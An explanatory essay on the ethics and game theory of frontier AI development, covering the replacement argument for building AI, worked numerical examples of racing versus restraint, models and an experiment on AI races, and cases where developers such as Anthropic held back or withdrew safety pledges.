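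US developers are seldom more than a few months apart, which supports the first premise, at least for the next model. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a leader stopped for good, because followers learn from leaders and might progress more slowly without them. Some critics cite o1, an early OpenAI model that reasoned at length before answering. Other companies had been experimenting with the same idea but, according to these critics, invested heavily only after OpenAI had shown that it worked.

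If Anthropic closed, its staff and money would also move. Some engineers and investors would go to its rivals and speed them up, while others might go into safety research or leave the field. Carlsmith feels worse when he imagines the industry without Anthropic, but he warns that the comparison can mislead unless one also imagines what all its staff would be doing instead. Many people who worry about AI safety work at Anthropic, and without it they might be making other developers more careful.

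The second premise is that the developer would take more care than its rivals. Every developer is tempted to believe this of itself, and a developer that is safer than its rivals can still be very dangerous. Carlsmith says he is more comfortable with Anthropic's attitude to safety than with that of some competitors, but this is weak evidence because he was about to work there. He also thinks that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has a plan for building superintelligence at a risk that a prudent civilisation would accept. This criticism counts for more because it went against his interest.

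A company's caution can also weaken after people have relied on it. Carlsmith reports some evidence that early investors thought Anthropic had committed to not advancing the frontier. Anthropic now advances it. He believes the company was genuinely reluctant, since it made sacrifices to hold back, and he distinguishes giving up that reluctance from breaking a promise. That distinction affects how much to blame the company, but it matters less to the replacement argument, because anyone who supported Anthropic expecting it to stay behind the leaders has helped create another leader.

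This is also relevant to the third premise, about speed. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic's researchers have played a meaningful part in accelerating AI, citing Amodei's work on the early GPT models as an example. Amodei writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but neither he nor Carlsmith estimates by how much.

### A worked example

How much these facts matter is easier to see with numbers. The ones below are illustrative and do not estimate any real risk.

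Suppose that all frontier developers together do 100 units of work, and that one careful developer does 20 of them. Each unit of a rival's work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. The careful developer is a tenth safer, so each of its units adds 0.09 points. While it stays in the field, the total risk is:

(80 × 0.1) + (20 × 0.09) = 9.8%

Now suppose the developer leaves, and rivals replace all of its work immediately, only 80 per cent of it, or all of it after a six-month delay. In the last case, assume that safety researchers use the extra time to cut the risk by 0.05 points a month.

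| What rivals do after it leaves | Calculation | Risk | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all 20 units at once | 100 × 0.1 | 10.0% | Stay |
| Replace 16 of the 20 units | 96 × 0.1 | 9.6% | Leave |
| Replace all 20 units six months later | (100 × 0.1) − (6 × 0.05) | 9.7% | Leave |

The replacement argument succeeds only in the first row. If there is no delay, leaving reduces the risk whenever rivals replace less than 90% of the careful developer's work, because that work is 90% as risky as theirs. A developer that is only slightly safer than its rivals can therefore justify staying only if they would replace almost all of its work. One that is twice as safe could justify staying even if they replaced only a little over half.

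The third row depends on how people use the delay. A six-month delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 0.2 points in total. If safety researchers make little progress in that time, staying is again the better choice. The table also leaves out the harm from waiting longer for any medicines that AI might help find.

These verdicts are based only on outcomes. Even in the first row, Parfit could object that the developer belongs to a group that together creates a 9.8% risk, and Williams could say that an employee who deeply objects to the work should still refuse to do it.

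### The Race to the Top

The example does not yet include the fourth premise, that a developer at the frontier can improve its rivals. Amodei calls his version of this the "Race to the Top" and treats it as part of the reason for founding Anthropic. He means showing that responsible practices are possible and then using something like market pressure to spread them. He stresses that he does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

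Amodei says that other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and that its detailed analyses of risks help the public oversee the industry. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares these influences to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because many separate decisions push companies in the same direction without anyone organising them.

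Amodei is relying on his own experience, and he has an interest in the conclusion. But one recent episode fits his account. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI made the same promise. The White House accord that leading developers signed later that month recommended similar steps. One developer's promise can therefore spread within weeks, though a public challenge may have influenced rivals more than recruits or customers did. Mowshowitz praised both promises but thinks neither company has fully kept its own, because giving outsiders that much access is expensive and exposes trade secrets. The practice that spread was therefore partly weaker than the one Anthropic announced.

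Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to gain influence, then uses that influence to race towards better safety. Rivals respond to both races. This trade-off might be worthwhile if Anthropic's safety standard were high enough, but Mowshowitz considers the standard "woefully inadequate". He also sees no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build superintelligence safely, or would notice in time if it could not.

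Mowshowitz adds that a company can race to the top from second place. Amodei partly agrees, writing that a company which is not in the lead can still get others to improve, but has less influence on them. They disagree about how much influence a developer would lose by following closely behind the leader, and how much acceleration this would prevent. Mowshowitz also has a smaller worry that job candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about its practices, which would mislead the companies they turn down. He still thinks the effect of recruitment is usually good.

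Suppose, in the worked example, that the careful developer's presence makes its rivals' work 3% safer. Their 80 units then add 7.76 points instead of 8, and the total risk falls to about 9.6%, slightly below all three results for leaving. But if the developer's lead also prompts those rivals to do 3% more work, the total returns to about 9.8%, which removes almost all of the benefit. The third and fourth premises tend to conflict, because a developer that has little effect on how fast its rivals go may also have little effect on how carefully they work.

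### Joining or leaving a developer

An individual can apply the replacement argument to taking a job, just as a company can apply it to building AI. Carlsmith studied AI risk for about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a funder, before leaving to help write the guidelines for how Claude should think and behave. He puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He believes that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that a wiser world would not let Anthropic build superintelligence given what is known today.

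He joined anyway because he thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A frontier developer can study the most capable models directly, share evidence of danger that governments will take seriously, and support regulation. But he is wary of counting on Anthropic to do any of this when it would severely damage the business. He also thinks his own work could be good even if the company did more harm than good overall. He acknowledges that an employee tends to strengthen whatever the employer is doing, but believes some safety researchers are exceptions.

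George's colleague valued him partly because he would work less effectively than the other candidate, whereas Carlsmith hopes to do his job better than whoever would otherwise have it. This strengthens the replacement argument in one way, since good work on a model's behaviour could reduce the danger. But such work also improves Anthropic's products and makes its reputation for safety more credible, which helps the company compete.

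He takes several risks of joining seriously. An employee may come to share the company's views, depend on its pay or speak less freely, and outsiders may treat the decision to join as an endorsement. He agreed with Anthropic that he could write about AI without its approval, except about his own work there, and he published his disagreements with the company before he started. These precautions deal with the risks he can see but are less effective against a gradual change in his judgement, which he might not notice.

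One commenter on Carlsmith's post said it read like a complete case against working at Anthropic, and thought he could do more as a lobbyist or diplomat seeking an international treaty. Carlsmith had argued that people inside a developer can also promote restraint, and that safety research is needed whether or not governments agree to slow down. Neither can show what he would have achieved in the other role. But the comment identifies a gap in many uses of the replacement argument, which compare taking a job with leaving it to someone else and omit what the person could do instead. Glover's scientist, for example, could at least have looked for more useful research.

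Other critics argue that if a developer publicly quit, its rivals would change what they do. If a company gave up a business worth billions because it feared causing human extinction, many people would take that danger more seriously, including staff at other developers and their friends. Defenders of Anthropic answer that the other developers would probably carry on. No frontier developer has shut down for this reason, so there is no direct evidence either way.

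Williams thought that George's example would influence hardly anyone, because his role was not public enough and other people's minds were probably made up. He noted that precedents matter more when someone prominent acts in public. Glover similarly thought that refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have a large effect. The critics' argument is therefore much stronger against the people who run frontier AI companies than against most of their employees, because a chief executive who closed one would be more likely to influence others than an engineer who left quietly.

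An exit can go wrong, however. Staff might join a less careful developer, and a government might conclude that it had lost one of its more cooperative companies. A partial exit would avoid some of these problems. Carlsmith suggests that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race and devote itself to advocacy, or to safety research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would do so.

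### When every developer uses the argument

If five developers all accept the replacement argument, each predicts that the others would continue without it, and each is right because the others have made the same prediction. The first premise, that others would build AI anyway, is then true mainly because everyone believes it. The second premise, that the developer is safer than whoever would replace it, can't be true of all five. It is false of the least careful developer, who may still sincerely believe it. Governments can reason in the same way. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and an official in Beijing could say the same about companies in California.

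Glover's idea of a spiral describes how such a situation gets worse. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. Similarly, each new developer gives the existing ones a reason to hurry, and their hurry persuades someone else that the field needs a more careful competitor. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI for roughly that reason. A spiral can also run the other way, with one company's restraint making it safer for the next to hold back. Glover warned that people usually can't tell in advance where a spiral will begin or how fast it will go, so a single developer can't be sure its restraint would achieve nothing.

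In the worked example, the careful developer's decision to stay or leave changes the risk by at most 0.2 percentage points. Each developer can truthfully say that its own choice, considered separately, hardly matters, but if they all stopped, the whole 9.8% risk would disappear.

One argument for restraint is that a developer should act on the policy it would want every developer to follow, which would be to stop. Carlsmith rejects this argument because some developers seem determined to continue whatever anyone else does, and nobody can influence them by setting an example. He is probably right that this defeats the case for stopping unconditionally, but restraint by the others could still help. If five developers each did an equal share of the field's work and four stopped, the last would have to replace 80% of that work, perhaps without rivals to learn from, and would take longer to reach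 the same point. It would also be much easier to regulate than the whole industry.

Carlsmith concludes that developers should support enforceable limits on everyone, including themselves. A developer that relies on the replacement argument has a particular reason to support them, since it has said that its work is acceptable only because of what its rivals do. If it resists a workable limit on itself and its rivals, it can no longer say that it is building AI only because others would.

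Glover ended by suggesting, half-seriously, that people should sometimes keep quiet about the argument even when it is sound, because others will misuse it. AI executives tend to make it openly. When one says that stopping alone would be pointless, rivals learn that the company will not stop, which gives them another reason to continue. An executive could instead encourage rivals to consider stopping by naming those that would have to stop and promising to stop if they did.

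## When competing companies would have reason to slow down

A company that promises to stop if its rivals stop is likely to keep the promise only if it would rather stop with them than go on alone. Its preference depends on how much it would earn, how likely a disaster is and how much it cares about people outside the company. A small example, in which all the numbers are illustrative, shows how these factors combine.

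### A worked example

Two companies each choose once whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each makes a profit of 6. If only one races, it makes 10 by taking customers from the other, which makes 2. If both race, each makes 5, because both spend more and neither gains customers. Racing may also cause a disaster that wipes out both companies' profits. The chance of this is zero if both hold back, 15% if one races and 20% if both race.

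Each company also subtracts w times the probability of disaster, where w is how much it cares about harm to everyone else, in the same units as profit. A company that cares only about profit has w = 0. If w = 20, the company counts the harm to outsiders as a loss of 20 units, over three times what it earns when both hold back. Its expected payoff from racing alone is then (10 × 0.85) − (20 × 0.15) = 5.5.

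| What the company and its rival do | w = 0 | w = 20 | w = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| The company races, its rival holds back | 8.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| The company holds back, its rival races | 1.7 | −1.3 | −5.8 |
| Both race | 4.0 | 0.0 | −6.0 |

With w = 0, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whether its rival holds back (8.5 against 6) or races (4 against 1.7), so both race and get 4, when they could have had 6 by both holding back. With w = 20, they are in an assurance game. Each prefers to hold back if the other does (6 against 5.5) and to race if the other races (0 against −1.3). With w = 50, each does better by holding back whatever its rival does, though the advantage is small if the rival races (−5.8 against −6).

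A company has to care a good deal about other people to get out of the prisoner's dilemma, with w above roughly 17. At w = 10, it minds the harm to outsiders more than the loss of its whole profit, but it would still race. To hold back while its rival races, it needs a w above roughly 46, because holding back alone only cuts the risk from 20% to 15%.

The two companies may also have different values of w. If one has w = 0, it will race regardless, and a rival with w = 20 that expects this will race too. The risk is then 20%, the same as if both companies had w = 0.

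Greater danger doesn't always give competitors a reason to slow down either. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe a race between two states. Each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, and if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They argue that racing carries several catastrophic risks, including nuclear instability, and cut the payoff from mutual racing to 1. But a state would still do better by racing, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Greater danger makes mutual restraint stable only if it reduces what a state or company gets by racing alone, as it does in the worked example when w is high. The paper's case against racing depends more on the claim that a state can influence whether its opponent races.

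### How much trust restraint needs

In the assurance game, a company has to judge how likely its rival is to hold back. With w = 20, a company that holds back gains 0.5 if its rival does too and loses 1.3 if its rival races. Holding back is worthwhile only if the company is more than 72% confident that its rival will do the same, since 1.3 ÷ (0.5 + 1.3) = 0.72. With w = 30, the threshold falls to 29%.

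In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, gave an early general account of what helps companies cooperate. They said that companies cooperate when each keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, even if they still compete in other ways, and identified five factors that make this more likely. In the worked example, with w = 20, changing any one of the profits by one unit in the right direction reduces the trust a company needs to about half.

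| Factor | Meaning | Change to the example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | The company is surer that its rival will cooperate | None | 72% |
| Shared upside | Cooperating together is worth more | Profit when both hold back rises from 6 to 7 | 46% |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | Profit from holding back alone rises from 2 to 3 | 47% |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a rival's restraint gains less | Profit from racing alone falls from 10 to 9 | 49% |
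| Shared downside | Mutual racing is worse | Profit when both race falls from 5 to 4 | 50% |

Customers, courts and regulators can all give companies reason to slow down. If customers pay more for safe products, companies gain more when they all take care, and a company loses less by taking care while others race. Fines and liability for damage make racing less attractive, whether a company races alone or its competitors race too. But Askell and colleagues thought these incentives were weaker for AI than in older industries. Buyers can't easily tell how safe a model is, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it. A company also can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

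If a company shows more trust in its rival, the rival has reason to trust it more in return, and the same is true of distrust. Companies that face the same choice repeatedly can build trust early and punish anyone who breaks it. But Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid progress in AI would make the situation more like a single choice, with less time to build trust or respond to a breach. They also pointed out that being first might bring little advantage in AI, as in some other industries, in which case companies would have less reason to race.

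### Confidence in one's own safety

So far the two companies have agreed about the danger. Suppose instead that a company with w = 20 trusts its own methods more than its rival's. It puts the probability of disaster at 5% if only it races, 30% if only its rival races, and still 20% if both race.

Racing alone now seems to be worth (10 × 0.95) − (20 × 0.05) = 8.5, which beats the 6 from mutual restraint. Holding back while the rival races seems to be worth (2 × 0.7) − (20 × 0.3) = −4.6, which is worse than the 0 from racing too. Racing has become the better choice whatever the rival does, although the company's concern for other people hasn't changed.

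Concern for others can even strengthen the case for racing. If the rival races, this company does better by 2.6 + 0.1w if it races too, an advantage that grows with its concern for others. The company thinks racing protects the public from a more dangerous competitor. With these beliefs, even a company with w = 50 would race whatever its rival did.

If the company distrusts its rival but is realistic about its own risk, it is still in an assurance game, but to hold back it must be 90% confident that the rival will too, up from 72%. Overconfidence about itself is more harmful. If the company puts its own risk below about 13%, when the true figure is 15%, racing alone looks better than mutual restraint. The margin is this small because w = 20 is close to the point where the prisoner's dilemma begins. With w = 30, the company would have to put its own risk below 10%.

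One such company is enough to end mutual restraint, because a more realistic rival with w = 20 will expect it to race and will race too. If both companies think this way, at least one must be wrong, as when every developer relies on the replacement argument. Askell and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a company might release a system it considers worse than no system at all because it thinks a rival's would be even worse.

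A company may be safer than its rival, so high confidence isn't always a mistake. But developers find it hard to measure the safety of their own models, and they have a commercial reason to believe a favourable answer. Outside tests would help more than promises between the companies, because the problem is a disagreement about facts.

### Racing and pacing over time

Real companies don't choose just once. They can speed up, slow down and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, studied two companies that can change speed at any time and care only about profit. The paper is dated 24 September 2026, twelve days after Amodei's essay on pacing, and asks when such companies would slow down without government intervention. Their model has four parts:

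1. Capability: each company develops at any speed from zero (pausing) to one (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past development, so it loses nothing by pausing except time. The frontier is the capability of whichever company is ahead.
2. The safety threshold: this is the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can cope with. It rises at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than racing.
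3. The shared hazard: there is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both companies' profits for good. The hazard never falls, and may rise, as the frontier moves further ahead of safety.
4. Profit: a company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β. Developing faster has no direct cost.

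Companies that start level on the threshold can pace by developing at speed g, which keeps them on it and free of risk. If they both race, profits grow faster but the hazard begins. Profits grow at a rate of α − β when both race and g(α − β) when both pace, so racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth. To compare this with a hazard that changes over time, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, λ, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. Joint pacing pays both companies at least as well as joint racing if:

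λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

In other words, the yearly risk from racing must be at least as large as the extra yearly growth in profit.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that α is 20% a year, β is 10%, safety advances at half the speed of racing, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both companies race and 5% if both pace. Pacing is more profitable for both only if the hazard is at least 5% a year. Companies that cared only about profit would accept any lower hazard, and a 5% yearly hazard means about a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would find pacing easier to sustain if they also counted the losses to society, as the companies with a high w do in the worked example.

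### When pacing is stable

Two companies won't necessarily do what would benefit them both. Economists call a pair of strategies an equilibrium if neither company can gain by changing its own strategy while the other keeps to its plan. If each company can see the other's capability, pacing can be an equilibrium whenever it benefits both, because if one broke away from a tie, its rival would race to catch up.

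But racing can be an equilibrium at the same time. A company that is level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival then sets the frontier. A company with a small lead can reduce the danger, but only until the rival catches up. During that time the leader gives up growth of (1 − g)α, which is more than (1 − g)(α − β) because the rival isn't slowing down too. Racing therefore stops being an equilibrium only when λ is greater than (1 − g)α, or 10% a year with the numbers above.

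This gives three regions. The table uses the same illustrative numbers and assumes that companies discount future profits at 30% a year, which makes joint pacing worth four years of current profit. The last column covers hidden progress, discussed below.

| Hazard when racing | Value of joint racing, in years of current profit | What is an equilibrium if capability is public | Longest delay in seeing a rival's progress at which pacing is still an equilibrium |
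|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 4.2 | Racing only | None |
| 6% a year | 3.8 | Racing and pacing | About 10 months |
| 9% a year | 3.4 | Racing and pacing | About 6 years |
| 12% a year | 3.1 | Pacing only | Any |

The middle region resembles the assurance game. Both companies would be better off if both paced themselves, but neither can bring this about by slowing down on its own. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a small lead slows to the pace of safety while its rival races on. The rival catches up, the race resumes, and the first company ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed down. That loss is small, but it is enough to deter a company that doesn't expect its rival to slow down too.

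Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, because companies give up less growth by waiting for it. Patience also helps if the hazard rises as companies get further ahead of safety, because patient companies give more weight to the greater dangers late in a race. If the hazard rises steadily with that distance, however, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

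Even cooperation between the companies might not be safe. If they are patient enough, taking turns at risky development can benefit both more than slowing down together. A government that wanted no risk at all could not rely on the companies' shared interest to eliminate it.

### The company that is behind

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a company that is behind always races. The hazard depends only on the leader, so the follower earns more by catching up and adds no danger until it draws level. Slowing down would also gain it nothing, because the leader would have to wait longer and would be less willing to. The leader usually slows down or pauses until the two are level, and then they pace together.

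The leader may race a little further ahead before pausing. If the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth and continued risk, so the leader does better by racing forever. Two companies that are level will also race if they start too far above the threshold. Companies that wait until they are well past the threshold before agreeing to slow down may therefore have no reason to keep the agreement.

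*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, models two states that each choose once whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. A trailing competitor is more dangerous in this model because the risk depends on how careful the winner was, and a state that cuts corners may overtake one that has paused. The paper describes four situations. Both states pause in the first, and both race in the second. In the third, Trust, each would pause if it expected the other to. In the fourth, Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of getting ahead.

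The two models give different results for the laggard because Fudenberg and Koh let the leader respond. In their model, a laggard that overtook the leader would soon have a rival racing after it, whereas Roussel and colleagues' laggard needs to win only once. Which is more realistic depends partly on whether the leading company could restart quickly enough after a pause, and on whether only the most capable AI model is dangerous. A less capable AI model with poor safeguards might still help someone make a weapon, which the first model leaves out.

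### Hidden progress

Developers have more capable models internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay before a new capability becomes visible to the rival, earns money or creates risk. With this delay, a company can race in secret while its rival continues to pace. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing too, it can't close the first company's lead.

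A longer delay makes cheating more attractive because it allows a larger lead. With a hazard of 6% a year, the pacing in the table survives a delay of about 10 months but not a longer one. At 9%, it survives a delay of about six years, because the danger discourages cheating. If the hazard is too low for pacing to benefit both companies, no amount of openness helps. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium in this version of the model at every level of risk, though under a weaker definition of equilibrium than before.

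A developer may gain by letting others see its unreleased work, as long as its rivals do the same. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR could make this work visible from inside the companies. Rivals would have to learn enough from the evaluators to know whether someone was racing, so reports that only the developer or a government could read would not help them find out sooner. OpenAI's promise to publish its progress on perplexity would help if the figures covered models still in development.

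However, openness may not always reduce racing. Roussel and colleagues describe an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a disaster more likely, because companies that know the race is close cut corners. Each company in that model decides once and can't respond to what the other does. Openness is more useful when companies can punish a rival for breaking away, and may be harmful otherwise.

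### An experiment on falling behind

These models assume that companies calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how real people behave in a race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs and 2,888 decisions.

Each participant played a company developing a technology against one competitor. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share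 of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The game strongly rewards small risks. Over the expected length of nine rounds, two people who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. Someone who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who always chose Safe would win the race and could expect about 99 units, even in the group with the highest risk. If both always chose Unsafe, they could expect about 61 units each with a maximum risk of 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

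People chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% of the time in the groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was only 0.03 on a standard scale where 0.2 counts as a small effect. They had also predicted that people's general attitude to risk would matter, but found no sign that it did. They added the 10% group later, and it differed from the other two by 0.34 and 0.32 on the same scale.

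After these predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their opponents. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a participant's odds of choosing it were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise an even chance to 70%. In more detailed analyses, the odds were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high for participants whose own last choice had been Safe. In the analysis planned in advance, which gave each pair its own baseline, the effect was smaller still and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

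The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, which would turn an even chance into 57%. This result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each person's first choice. Among people who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that falling behind makes people reckless, but establishing it would take a new study designed to test it.

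The experiment is also a limited guide to AI companies. Participants had no shared danger to avoid, because a setback hurt only the person who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure, but every participant faced the same kind of competition, so the researchers could not measure the effect of reducing it. The participants were individuals playing for a few pounds, without boards, investors or years of experience with their competitor. The most useful finding is that participants tended to copy their opponents, which suggests that one company's visible decision to cut corners, or possibly to stop doing so, could spread.

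### More than two companies

Most of these models have two players, while the AI industry has at least half a dozen serious competitors in two countries. Roussel and colleagues, drawing on the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, expect that a pause would be rational in fewer situations with more players. In the worked example, a company with w = 20 needed to be 72% confident that its rival would hold back. If it had four rivals who decided independently, and any one of them could spoil the arrangement by racing, it would need to be about 92% confident that each would hold back, since 0.92⁴ is about 0.72.

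Assuming that companies decide independently is probably too pessimistic. They watch each other, so one company's restraint may persuade others, and a public agreement could persuade several at once. But if the hazard depends on the most capable AI system, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, then among the companies with the resources to reach the frontier, the one least willing to slow down determines the danger. Restraint by the others would still help if it slowed that company down.

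A larger gap between competitors can make restraint easier or harder. Askell and colleagues argue that a company with a comfortable lead has less reason to trade safety for speed, and that a close race makes cooperation harder. Roussel and colleagues likewise expect the pressure to race to be strongest when two states are nearly level. But in their Subversion case, a large gap leads the laggard to gamble. Leads among US developers are small, so the pressure of a close race is probably the more relevant problem for them.

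### When nobody knows the risk

The models also assume that the players know how dangerous racing is. Roussel and colleagues put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of researchers who disagree widely. Their formulas give a result similar to the worked example's. For two evenly matched states in a race where the winner takes everything, a joint pause becomes stable once losing control of AI would be about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. A state would pause whatever its rival did only if losing control would be about 8.9 times as bad as winning safely would be good.

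If the assumed risk is 5%, the figure for a joint pause rises from 1.6 to 2.9. Two states, or two companies, could therefore agree about how bad a catastrophe would be and still disagree about whether to pause, because they believed different surveys. Evidence that racing is more dangerous than people think would make restraint easier, but only if it persuaded the least worried companies.

### Agreeing on what is safe

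Pacing depends most heavily on the safety threshold. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both companies can see exactly where the threshold is, so they always know whether either has crossed it. No measurement shows where it is for real AI systems, and each developer decides for itself which tests to run and what result is good enough.

A company might train a more capable model because it believes its safety methods can handle it, while a rival using stricter tests concludes that the company has broken their agreement. One way Fudenberg and Koh sustain pacing is a threat to race forever after any departure, and under that threat a single disagreement of this kind would end restraint permanently. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that companies may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping to an agreement. They thought that some willingness to forgive could prevent a misunderstanding from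 becoming a cycle of distrust. However, a company that forgives honest mistakes will also forgive some deliberate violations.

Developers could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on tests and on what each result would require them to do. A crude limit that everyone can check, such as a cap on the computing power used in training, might hold up better than a more accurate one that depends on judgement. But a company that found a more efficient training method could race without breaking the limit.

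Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that measuring danger is of little use to a developer that can't stop. They adopt a simple model from Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as developers stay within the range that safety research can handle. Tests can show that a new model would fall outside that range, but someone must then be able to halt its development or release. Much of today's safety research consists of such tests, so racing makes that research less useful, even though it is supposed to make racing safe.

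They also question whether safety advances at a fixed speed. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study models at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. Racing would then slow the progress of safety relative to capability, which strengthens the case for pacing. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers learn most from the newest models and will increasingly use AI to do their work, so a pause would slow them down too. If the supporters are right, a developer that pauses to let safety catch up could wait a long time, and would have less reason to pause.

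## What companies have done when restraint was costly

Developers have had several chances to hold back when doing so meant giving up something valuable, and their choices are better evidence of what they might do next than any model. It helps to compare the cases on five points: what the company gave up, what prompted the restraint, whether outsiders could verify it, how rivals responded and how long it lasted.

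In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but few of them ran a company that could have trained such a system, and no leading developer paused. Elon Musk signed, then launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. He could say he had broken no promise, because the letter asked for a pause by all developers, which never happened.

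### Holding back before anything went wrong

Amodei said in an interview quoted in NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT* that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but held it back for fear of starting an arms race. Once ChatGPT was out, Anthropic decided the race had begun anyway and released Claude in March 2023. Amodei thinks the delay gave the world a few more months but probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

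A company in an assurance game would hold back like this until a rival moved. But Amodei doesn't say that Anthropic told its rivals it was waiting, and restraint that rivals don't know about gives them no reason to wait too.

In February 2025, Anthropic delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to run more safety tests, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. The model was almost ready when safety staff warned Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, that it might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing out their own models, and he was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion, but he ordered the tests. After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision painful, though a week's delay is a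 small sacrifice.

Anthropic gave up more with Mythos. The company had models of this class in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. In October, Amodei listed this delay among nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). He estimated that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months.

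Outsiders could confirm that Mythos's general release came after Anthropic announced the model in April, but the February date comes from the company itself. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement despite the restriction. By October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Defenders therefore had a few months to prepare before a rival's model offered attackers similar capabilities.

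### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic made those decisions case by case, but in September 2023 it had also published a standing pledge, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic promised to stop training any model that passed a set level of capability unless it was sure the model was safe. This restraint was unilateral, meaning it did not depend on what rivals did.

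Anthropic had begun to loosen the policy by 2025. It had originally promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time any model needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need the third level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* revealed that the company had not published everything it had promised about the fourth. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the original commitment. It later added that its current policy did state which capabilities would require the fourth level, but the policy still lacked the detailed tests meant to give early warning.

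In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, which PC Gamer quoted, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is a version of the replacement argument, and it is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a company level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down.

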